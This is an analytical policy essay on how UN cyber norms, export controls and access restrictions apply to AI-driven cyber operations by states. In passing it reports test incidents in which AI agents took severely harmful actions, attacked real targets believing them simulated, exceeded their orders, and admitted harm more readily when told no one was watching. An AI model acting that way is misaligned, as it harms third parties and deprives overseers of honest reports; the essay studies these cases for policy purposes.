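### Whether a state intends what its agent does

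A state can be responsible for an act it did not intend. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the most widely cited rules on state responsibility. Under those rules, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An AI agent is not an official, and the simplest view is that it is a tool, so whatever it does is part of the operation that the state's officials launched. Whether the agent is treated as a tool or like an official, a government cannot disown an attack by saying that the agent exceeded its orders.

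Scholars have not examined this subject thoroughly. Boutin notes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that state responsibility remains relatively underexplored in debates about AI, and that most attention has gone to autonomous weapons.

Intention is harder to establish. Suppose a military unit launches an AI agent against a foreign power company, and part of a city loses electricity. Whether the unit intended the outage depends on what it ordered and what it knew.

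| What the unit ordered | What it knew about the agent | Did it intend the blackout? |
|---|---|---|
| A blackout, with the agent choosing the substation | It could carry out the order | Yes |
| Spying only | It had shown no tendency to damage systems | No |
| Spying only | It had often damaged systems in tests | Only if "intentionally" covers recklessness |

In the first case, the unit meant to damage the grid, so it does not matter that no person chose the substation. The last case is the difficult one. Norm (f) is better read as covering foreseeable harm from code designed to spread by itself, and the same reading makes sense for an agent with a known tendency to cause damage. Otherwise, a government could avoid the norm by giving such an agent a harmless order.

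Testing an AI agent can show what harm was foreseeable. Anthropic simulated a misconfigured exercise and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but a government that launched its own agent despite similar results could hardly claim that the damage was unforeseeable.

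If only actual knowledge counts, governments have a reason not to test their agents carefully, because others can later hold what they learn against them. A government that was careless can plead ignorance. Judging states by what they should have known would remove that advantage, but it would go beyond the text of the norm, so states would have to agree to it.

An accidental blackout could still be illegal. Under the Commission's rules, a state can breach an obligation without meaning to, unless that obligation requires intent. France holds that harmful effects on its territory violate its sovereignty. On that view, the blackout might break the law without breaking norm (f), and the voluntary norm would then require less of states than the law does.

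### Why an agent's reasoning is poor evidence

Critics object that nobody can reliably say why an AI system acted as it did. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) points out that even designers find these systems' internal processes difficult to interpret, and that the systems' behaviour may change over time. Outcomes can therefore be hard to trace to a specific human decision.

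Anthropic ran into this problem. In July it said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When they questioned it afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it no outside observer would see the answer.

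An agent's records are therefore good evidence of what it did but poor evidence of why. A government could produce a log in which its agent calls a hospital's server a practice target, but that would not show that the agent had really mistaken the server for one.

Defenders of the norms can reply that norm (f) concerns the state's intention, not the software's. Investigators would ask who launched the agent, what they told it to do, what they knew about it and what limits they set. The limits matter, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A unit that omits a limit that would probably have worked is partly to blame for what follows.

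The reply is right in principle, but much of the evidence would be in the attacker's files. Victims of human hackers can often infer the purpose of an attack from how it unfolds. In Poland, the attackers changed settings in ways that slowed repairs, which was part of why investigators concluded that the attack was meant to destroy equipment. If an AI agent had made those changes, it might have chosen the method itself instead of following an order, so the changes would be weaker evidence of the attackers' intent.

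States could reduce the doubt by building on the UN experts' 2021 advice to review and oversee operations that affect another country's infrastructure. For AI agents, a review could record the order, the test results, the permitted targets and the means of stopping the agent. A government accused of an attack could then show this record to others, if it were willing to admit that it carried out the operation.

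### When hosting a model becomes knowing support

A state can also break norm (f) by knowingly supporting someone else's operation. Many attackers will use a model that runs on a company's computers, often in another country, so the government of the country hosting those computers may be accused of supporting the operation.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. If the attribution is right, hackers backed by China used an American company's model. That does not mean the United States supported them, because a government does not automatically know what a company knows, and a company that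 offers a service to the public does not necessarily support everything customers do with it.

The answer might change if the government found out and let the operation continue. Suppose a company reports an attack in progress, and an intelligence agency asks it to leave the attackers' accounts open so the agency can watch them. A delay of a few days to identify and warn the victims would be easy to defend. If the agency watched for months while hospitals lost their records, the government would be knowingly allowing the attack. A victim could reasonably call that a breach of norm (c), even if it did not amount to support.

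Proving what a government knew is an old problem. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships. The court said that a state's control over territory doesn't by itself prove that it knows what happens there. But because that state also controls so much of the evidence, the court allowed the victim to rely on indirect proof. Albania had watched its coast closely, which made ignorance implausible. Few governments watch what customers ask an AI model to do, so a similar inference would usually be weaker.

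Even the companies may find out about an incident late. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records, leaving out some that should have been included. It found an incident from January 2026 only in August, and then widened its search to about 481 million records. A host government is unlikely to know about an incident that the provider has not noticed. A duty to know sooner might require extensive monitoring of what people type into AI systems, which would conflict with the protection of privacy in norm (e).

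### What the host state has to do

To take the reasonable steps that norm (c) expects, a government could ask the company hosting a model to suspend the account, preserve the records and identify the customer. This is simpler than tracing an attack through a chain of hijacked computers, because one company controls the model and can cut off access.

Companies sometimes act before any government asks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and officials who receive such intelligence can no longer claim that they did not know about the operation.

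Norm (c) may not cover criminals acting for themselves, as with ransomware gangs. The victim state could instead request help under norm (h). Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* notes that this norm extends to malicious activity coming from the host state's territory. If an agent is attacking a water company, the victim's government does not have to prove who is behind the attack before asking the host state to have the model cut off.

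The host has less control when attackers download a model and run it themselves. The developer then has no account to close, and the country where the developer is based may have no connection with the attack. Its government may know that somebody will misuse a freely available model, but that is different from knowing about a particular operation. Norm (c) would apply to the country where the attackers rent computers, which can be several countries at once. Switzerland told the July session that malicious operations commonly pass through rented servers and hijacked consumer devices in third countries, according to the United Nations transcript.

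States have not agreed on what norm (c) requires, even for ordinary attacks. In the 2025 United Nations report, they said only that they would welcome further discussion to build common understandings of it. Hosted models would be a good subject for that discussion because the steps a host can take are unusually clear.

### From a model to a state

Identifying the model used in an attack does little by itself to identify the state responsible, because thousands of customers may use the same model. Investigators still have to link the model to an account, the account to a person and the person to a government. Code written by a language model can also lack the traits that help analysts recognise a group of hackers, as investigators found with one of the destructive programs used in Poland.

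A hosted model can leave better evidence with its provider, which may have the customer's payment details, the times of use and the instructions the customer typed. The instructions are especially valuable for norm (f), because they may show what the attackers wanted. With human hackers, the equivalent orders usually stay inside an intelligence agency. An operator can lie to the model by calling an attack an authorised test, but the lie may be evidence that the operator knew the attack was not allowed.

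Rival governments may not trust the provider, however. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia complained at the July session that major ICT developers, including AI companies, often work as contractors for intelligence agencies and defence ministries. Russia has an obvious interest in discrediting Western accusations, but its concern has some basis, since a company with government contracts has a reason to please the government.

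Independent investigators could make a company's evidence more credible. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate its test incidents. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. A similar arrangement could help confirm an accusation against a state if a company were willing to open its records.

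Evidence from AI providers doesn't help much with a government that runs its own model on its own computers, since no outside provider has the logs. Intelligence agencies with enough money and expertise will probably do this for their most sensitive operations. Provider evidence may therefore expose careless attackers and the clients of commercial services more often than the most capable states.

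### Speed

Some critics argue that the norms work too slowly for AI. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore said at the July session that AI shortens the time attackers need to find and exploit flaws, and lets them run thousands of attacks at once at low cost. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an agent may finish before its victim has contacted a host government. European governments took more than six months to publicly blame Russia for the attacks in Poland.

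The reply is that norm (f) applies to the decision to launch an attack, which a person can still make slowly. A rule against sabotaging hospitals still applies when the sabotage takes an hour instead of a month. Punishment afterward can also deter attacks, although the record since 2015 gives little reason to expect it will.

This reply works for the prohibition but less well for the norms on cooperation. Norms (c) and (h) are most useful while an attack is still going on, and a request that passes through two foreign ministries may take days. Governments could arrange in advance for technical contacts to reach model providers at any hour. The UN's directory of contacts connects governments with each other, so each host government would still need its own arrangements with companies.

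Speed also makes norm (b) harder to follow. Under that norm, a victim should weigh the evidence before blaming anyone. A government worried about fast attacks might let its own agent strike back automatically at the computer an attack seems to come from. In the Polish case, one such computer was used by a children's programming school. A state can avoid attacking a bystander like this by requiring a person to approve any counterattack, while still letting software block intruders on the state's own network.

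### Wider access

AI also lets more people carry out serious attacks, but the norms apply only to states and do not restrain a gang that can run its own agent. Türkiye warned in July that capabilities once limited to a few highly capable actors may become available to criminal networks and terrorist organisations. Greece expected advanced capabilities to become widely available soon, according to the United Nations transcript of the following day.

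Defenders of the norms can answer that they also cover how states respond to harmful activity by others. States should cooperate against criminal use of ICTs under norm (d), deal with harmful activity on their territory under norm (c) and help victims under norm (h). More attackers would make these norms more important.

AI operations would also make the norms harder to follow. A small country's response team might have to handle many requests at once, and the 2021 guidance expects states to do only what is feasible. France told the July session that a new divide could open between countries that can access the most advanced models and assess their risks, and those that cannot. Algeria feared that the digital divide would become a security divide. Training and equipment would help, but neither would stop a host state that prefers to tolerate the attackers.

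Wider access also makes an attack's sophistication a weaker clue to who carried it out. Investigators have long taken unusual sophistication to point towards a government, because few others had the people for such an attack. States acknowledged in the 2025 United Nations report that some non-state actors now have capabilities previously available only to states. As AI spreads these skills further, a government will find it easier to blame its own attack on criminals. This deniability threatens the norms more than speed does, because a state that can plausibly deny an attack has less to lose by breaking them.

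### Which forum should discuss AI

Governments agree that AI is changing cyber threats but disagree about what the Global Mechanism should do. UNIDIR's summary of the July session records that speakers described AI as a force multiplier. It also records a request not to duplicate other UN discussions of AI's impact and governance.

Estonia said that the Mechanism is not meant to negotiate international rules on AI governance, but should address AI's effects on cyber threats where these fall within its mandate. New Zealand wanted it to focus on building a shared understanding of those effects. Israel warned against duplication. France went further and wanted the thematic groups to examine how the existing framework applies to AI, "especially the voluntary norms". The digital rights organisation Access Now also asked the Mechanism to address AI-related risks, according to CADE's *Access Now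 urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026).

Türkiye made the most detailed proposal. It suggested shared risk assessments, information exchange about AI-enabled incidents, and voluntary norms for developing and deploying high-capacity AI models responsibly. It also wanted the measures to be technology-neutral, which is hard to reconcile with norms written for one kind of technology. Exchanging information about incidents fits more easily with the existing norms. If governments had to rely on companies' announcements, they might learn about the next runaway agent months after the incident.

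It is reasonable to want to avoid duplication, especially for small delegations that cannot attend every meeting, but AI-run cyber operations could end up being left out of every forum. Switzerland mentioned the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose mandate excludes military uses. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported in October that the UN was launching a separate effort on military uses. Debates about military AI have concentrated on autonomous weapons, while intelligence agencies carry out many cyber operations in peacetime. The Global Mechanism is the obvious place to discuss these operations because its norms already cover them.

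UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026) draws on experience with ICT security to inform future talks on military AI. It highlights where the two fields converge, as well as cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. The experience is useful partly as a warning, because states took 17 years to get from Russia's first proposal to the eleven norms and still disagree about how to respond to violations.

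### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have begun to discuss the subject directly. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

Accounts of the November meeting differ in content and in how firmly they commit anyone. Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, that agreement did not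 appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent's version is therefore the most specific but the least well documented. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House's written account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi recorded their view that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a similar text for military AI, either government could later deny the commitment or define it narrowly.

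Even a written promise of human involvement might not restrain a cyber agent much. An officer who approves the launch is involved, but the agent may then take thousands of steps that nobody reviews. To matter for norm (f), the promise would have to require approval for specific steps, such as any action that could interrupt a public service.

The incident channel could be more useful. If an American or Chinese AI agent exceeded its orders and entered the other country's power grid, the government that deployed it could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack and describe how to stop the agent. That government would have to admit to an operation it would rather keep secret, and its rival might not believe the explanation. It might still prefer admitting the operation to risking that its rival would mistake an accident for the start of a war.

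## Controlling tools and access instead of conduct

Governments have controlled trade in hacking tools for more than a decade without agreeing on a unit of cyber capability. An official deciding on an export licence needs a description of the product and a judgement about the customer, but doesn't need to count the exploits the customer already holds. These controls limit who can obtain a tool, but they don't limit how many tools a state can make and keep for itself. AI companies have begun to restrict access to their strongest models in a similar way, and China has proposed export controls on some AI technologies.

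### What the UN norms ask about tools and flaws

Under norm (i), states should keep supply chains trustworthy and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools. The 2021 UN report suggests that governments set up independent certification, prohibit backdoors (hidden ways into a product), and require manufacturers to consider security throughout a product's life. It does not define a malicious tool, even though defenders and criminals often use the same programs. Every UN member has accepted the norm, but it is hard to name a tool whose spread it has prevented.

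Under norm (j), states should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share remedies. The finder usually tells the manufacturer privately and waits for a patch before publishing. The 2021 experts suggested that states give security researchers legal protection and consider curbing the commercial trade in flaws. They also recommended policies for deciding how to handle flaws, but did not ask intelligence agencies to report every flaw they find, so a government can still keep some for its own use.

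The danger of keeping a flaw secret became clear in 2017. Hackers leaked EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. That November the United States published its rules for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret.

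Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule nominally carries out norm (j), but Western analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use the early reports to build exploits. A reporting rule can help a state develop cyber weapons if the state learns of a flaw well before users receive a patch.

### Export licences for intrusion software

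The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states on which weapons and dual-use products (those with both civilian and military uses) should need an export licence. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance technology to repressive governments, France and Britain led an effort that added intrusion software to its lists.

The *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that intrusion software is software designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, so that it can extract or change data and sometimes take control. Exporters need a licence for the systems that generate, deliver or control this software, but not for the software itself. According to the Stimson Center, the members wanted the controls to apply to producers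 of the software, not to the people targeted with it. If the software itself were controlled, a journalist who flew abroad with spyware on her phone might technically have exported it.

This definition needs no capability metric. It also does not have to separate weapons perfectly from ordinary tools, because a licensing officer can approve, one at a time, legitimate products that a ban with the same wording would outlaw.

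Defenders still face delay and paperwork. When the United States began writing the 2013 controls into its rules in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that the wording covered tools for testing networks, and feared it would make it harder for them to report flaws across borders. In 2016 and 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. These exemptions depend on what the user intends.

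Russia, the United States and most European countries belong to the arrangement. China and Israel do not, although Israel applies the lists under its own law. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and no member can veto another's exports. But changes to the lists need consensus, and the Stimson Center notes that Russian objections to new items have become more of a problem since 2022.

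New ways of selling hacking tools have also opened gaps in export controls. Some customers use software that stays on the vendor's server, and governments disagree about whether this counts as an export, Bromley and Brockmann report. Hackers for hire can break into a computer for a foreign client without sending any controlled product across a border. The European Union has a fallback power over unlisted surveillance tools that may be used for repression, but Bromley and Brockmann knew of no member state that had used it. A British official told them that Britain has used a similar power, which it widened in 2022.

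Evidence of the controls' effect is limited. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) credits export controls and sanctions with significant results. Governments now agree on which tools pose the greatest risks, licence applications create records of who sells what to whom, and prosecutors can charge companies that export without permission. It also identifies 188 makers of spyware and other surveillance tools in 31 states, about half of them in Europe. Of these companies, 68% are in the 43 states that have committed to using export controls against abuses, and about 60 are elsewhere.

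The spyware market has clearly survived controls. *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* (Starks, 2026) reports on a round of warnings Apple sent customers in October. The warnings show how widely spyware has spread, but not how much further it would have spread without controls. The record is longer for conventional weapons, and the Stimson Center cites a study of import data that found the arrangement caused no clear shift in the arms trade.

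### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools and services, mainly spyware, hackers for hire, and the trade in software flaws and exploits. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) now has 27 supporters, including the United States, Germany and Japan. China, Russia, Israel and India are not among them.

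The code defines proliferation as an uncontrolled spread that significantly increases access to these tools and the potential for irresponsible use. Its supporters set no threshold for "significantly". The undefined term is workable in a voluntary code, where each government applies it to its own exports, but it could not settle a dispute between two governments.

The code goes beyond export licences. Governments are major customers for intrusion tools, so they can refuse to buy from companies that behave irresponsibly. They can also discourage their own hackers from selling their skills to irresponsible buyers after leaving government. The code also restricts conduct, because supporters agree to use the tools only for lawful and necessary purposes and to record who authorises each use. Supporters expected AI to make the tools more widely available and harder to monitor.

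Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reported that 43 countries attended the conference but only 14 governments endorsed the text. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. They carry no penalties, so the pressure to comply has to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export.

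According to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, the campaign group Access Now wanted the guidelines to go further and had argued for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable a tool after selling it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center said countries are acting at home but nobody has a clear way to track what they do. Without such tracking, it will be hard to tell whether the Pall Mall Process has changed anything.

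Vetting customers also fails if the customer is a middleman. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies the secrecy of brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy. A vendor can truthfully report a sale to a respectable reseller and never learn who ends up using the product.

According to Martin, participants in the 2025 talks also accused Britain and France of wanting to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries. Any control on access is open to this objection, because the states that write the rules usually have the tools already.

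### Exchanging information on forces and models

In his RUSI commentary, Lewis proposes that governments exchange their doctrine for using cyber forces, along with figures on the forces' size and budgets. The exchange could be useful even if it didn't establish who is stronger, and the doctrine may be the most valuable part. If a government has declared which targets it rules out and who must approve an attack, a rival that catches that government's hackers in a power grid can compare their behaviour with the declaration.

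States can disclose some information about their cyber operations without exposing their tools. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Force published the principles behind its operations, and the publication gave rivals little help in defending themselves.

One weakness, according to Lewis, is that most existing exchanges take place among states that are unlikely to attack each other. He estimates that perhaps 50 countries have offensive cyber capabilities, and says that those whose statements would matter most, such as the United States, Russia and China, have held no regular security dialogue for over a decade. A government could also understate its forces at little risk, since nobody would inspect them. The proposal would be easy to try, but its effect between rivals is unknown.

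On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies adopted a related approach to AI in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which could make test results easier to compare.

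Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from the declaration without learning how any military uses them. The signatories also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but left open whether a new mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help.

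### Two levels of access to one model

Existing export lists fit general-purpose AI models badly because developers do not specially design these models for intrusion. The harness, the software that steers a model through an attack, probably fits the Wassenaar definition better, but defenders use similar software to test their networks. AI companies have instead controlled access to their models themselves.

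Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

A limit on the underlying model's capability could not distinguish between Fable and Mythos, because the difference is in the permission a customer has. An export licence similarly may allow a sale to one buyer and not another. Unlike most licensing officers, Anthropic can also watch how a customer uses the model and close the account. A government can do little about a tool that has already reached a foreign buyer.

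Restricting access depends on knowing who the customer is. The hackers behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 posed as employees of a legitimate security company. Criminals can also steal an approved customer's password or buy resold access. Anthropic's terms do not bind other developers or affect models that anyone can download, which trail the strongest models by some months. Restricted access can therefore delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it.

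That delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws first. But a private company then decides who counts as a defender. A large security company can easily apply for access to Mythos, while a small water utility may have nobody with the time or expertise to apply, even though it is among the more likely victims.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely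 exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

The exemption for online access makes sense if China mainly wants to keep its technology from foreign competitors, who can use a model through an app without obtaining a copy. With this exemption, the draft does less to prevent hacking, because an attacker only needs to use the model. Other governments disagree about whether controls cover the use of spyware on a vendor's server, and the draft settles the same question for AI in the way that suits attackers better. A provider could still monitor its foreign customers, as Anthropic does.

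Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration alone would show the government which companies are exporting what. It is too early to judge whether the controls will reduce misuse.

The United States has already tried to control model exports with a numerical threshold. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run a copy needs them. In May 2025, shortly before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A threshold like this becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build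 more capable models with the same amount of computing.

### Withheld findings in cryptography

Companies can also restrict access to what their models discover. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted who could learn about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) adds that they are building safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

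Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

Norm (j) is a poor fit for such findings. A manufacturer can patch an ordinary flaw in its product, often within weeks, but thousands of products may share one cryptographic method, and replacing it everywhere can take years. Publishing all the details at once would give attackers a long head start, so the companies have a good reason to withhold the details.

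While weaknesses in cryptography stay secret, other governments that may rely on it cannot prepare, and an intelligence agency that knows about the weaknesses might use them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy helps only if people use the time to prepare replacements.

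### What inspectors could check about AI

Limits on models would need stronger verification than a company's own access rules would. Researchers have proposed many verification methods, most of which rely on the fact that training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten. Some, such as satellite images and energy monitoring, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Others need access to its facilities or special features in its chips.

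Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a more detailed scheme for checking training runs:

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors collect snapshots from a sample of chips and check that they match the record.
4. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can secretly gather enough for a large training run.

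The table sets out what such methods might establish.

| Question | How inspectors might answer it | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Does a large data centre exist? | Satellite images, energy use, chip sales | Whether they would find one that a state had disguised |
| How much computing did a training run use? | Snapshots and training records | Whether the chips would resist tampering by a state |
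| What is a running model doing? | Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether they could tell attack from defence without exposing secrets |
| Does a hidden copy exist? | Whistleblowers and intelligence | Whether anyone could rule it out |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. It also found that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested. Engineers would have to show that the devices work even when the government that owns the building where they are installed is trying to defeat them.

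These proposals suit a limit on training better than a limit on hacking. Baker and colleagues considered AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. A cyber operation needs far less computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into a test network for a median cost of $168. An intelligence agency with a copy of a strong model could use a few servers to run many such attacks. Inspectors might therefore confirm that nobody was training a much larger model without knowing how governments were using the models they already had.

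### Four options for AI

The table compares four ways to reduce the danger from AI cyber capability.

| | Rules of conduct | Control of access | Limits on models | Exchange of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must states or companies measure? | No capability | Whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict | The most a model can do, or a substitute such as training compute | Nothing precise |
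| What must they observe? | The harm and who caused it | Who the customers are and what they do | Chips, data centres and training runs | Whether later conduct matches the statements |
| Whom does it bind? | States | Companies and their customers | States that join and developers under their control | Those who agree to share |
| How does it fail? | Attackers deny responsibility or escape punishment | Theft, resale, false identities and downloadable models | Hidden models, better harnesses and small-scale use | False or empty statements |
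| What does it cost defenders? | Almost nothing | Delay, and exclusion for some | Possible loss of the best tools for finding flaws | Little, unless it reveals weaknesses |

Current tests measure AI cyber capability well enough to support access controls, but not a treaty limit on what models can do. A company can restrict access to a model once a test shows that it can carry out serious attacks, even if the test missed some of its abilities. A treaty limit would require proof of the most a model can do, which these tests cannot give.

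Access controls and conduct norms also reach different attackers. Access controls can cut off a ransomware gang that depends on a company's model, even though the gang has accepted no UN norm. A major intelligence agency can run its own model and ignore a company's terms, but its government has accepted norm (f) and may have to answer for an attack. A gang with a downloaded model escapes both unless its host state acts.

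### The case for conduct alone

The best argument for relying on rules of conduct is that controls on tools do little to stop the states behind the worst attacks. If European governments are right that Russia's security service attacked Polish heat plants, export controls would not have stopped it, because the attackers needed little more than stolen or default passwords and destructive code they could write themselves. The same would apply to a state that built its own AI models.

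Controls on tools also burden people who are trying to prevent attacks, whereas a rule against conduct, such as sabotaging hospitals, doesn't restrict the tools defenders use. The 2015 dispute over the Wassenaar rules showed how easily a definition of intrusion software can cover ordinary security work. AI makes this problem worse because a defender and an attacker may ask a model to find the same flaw.

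Controls on access also raise a question of fairness, because they divide countries into those that have the tools and those that must ask for them, while a rule of conduct applies equally to the United States and Tonga. Governments that already fear a security divide in AI would have reason to resent such controls. They might also cooperate less on the norms if they suspected powerful states of using security as an excuse to protect their own companies.

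### The case for adding controls

The argument for combining conduct norms with access controls starts from the norms' weak record. Conduct norms depend on punishment after an attack, whereas access controls can prevent some attacks. A company can also impose access controls by itself, without waiting for consensus at the United Nations.

Controls can also help enforce the norms. An export licence records who bought a tool, and an AI provider's logs may show who gave an order. Either could supply some of the evidence that governments lack when they accuse a state of breaking norm (f). Bromley and Maletta suggest that states use the Global Mechanism to commit worldwide to controlling spyware exports, which would make norm (i) more concrete.

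Combining access controls with conduct norms is more persuasive for AI than either approach alone, provided the controls are narrow. Companies can restrict the most dangerous uses of a new model while approved defenders repair the flaws it finds, and governments can help smaller utilities and poorer countries gain approval. Companies should also review each restriction as downloadable models catch up, because once attackers can run an equally capable model themselves, the restriction mainly slows defenders.
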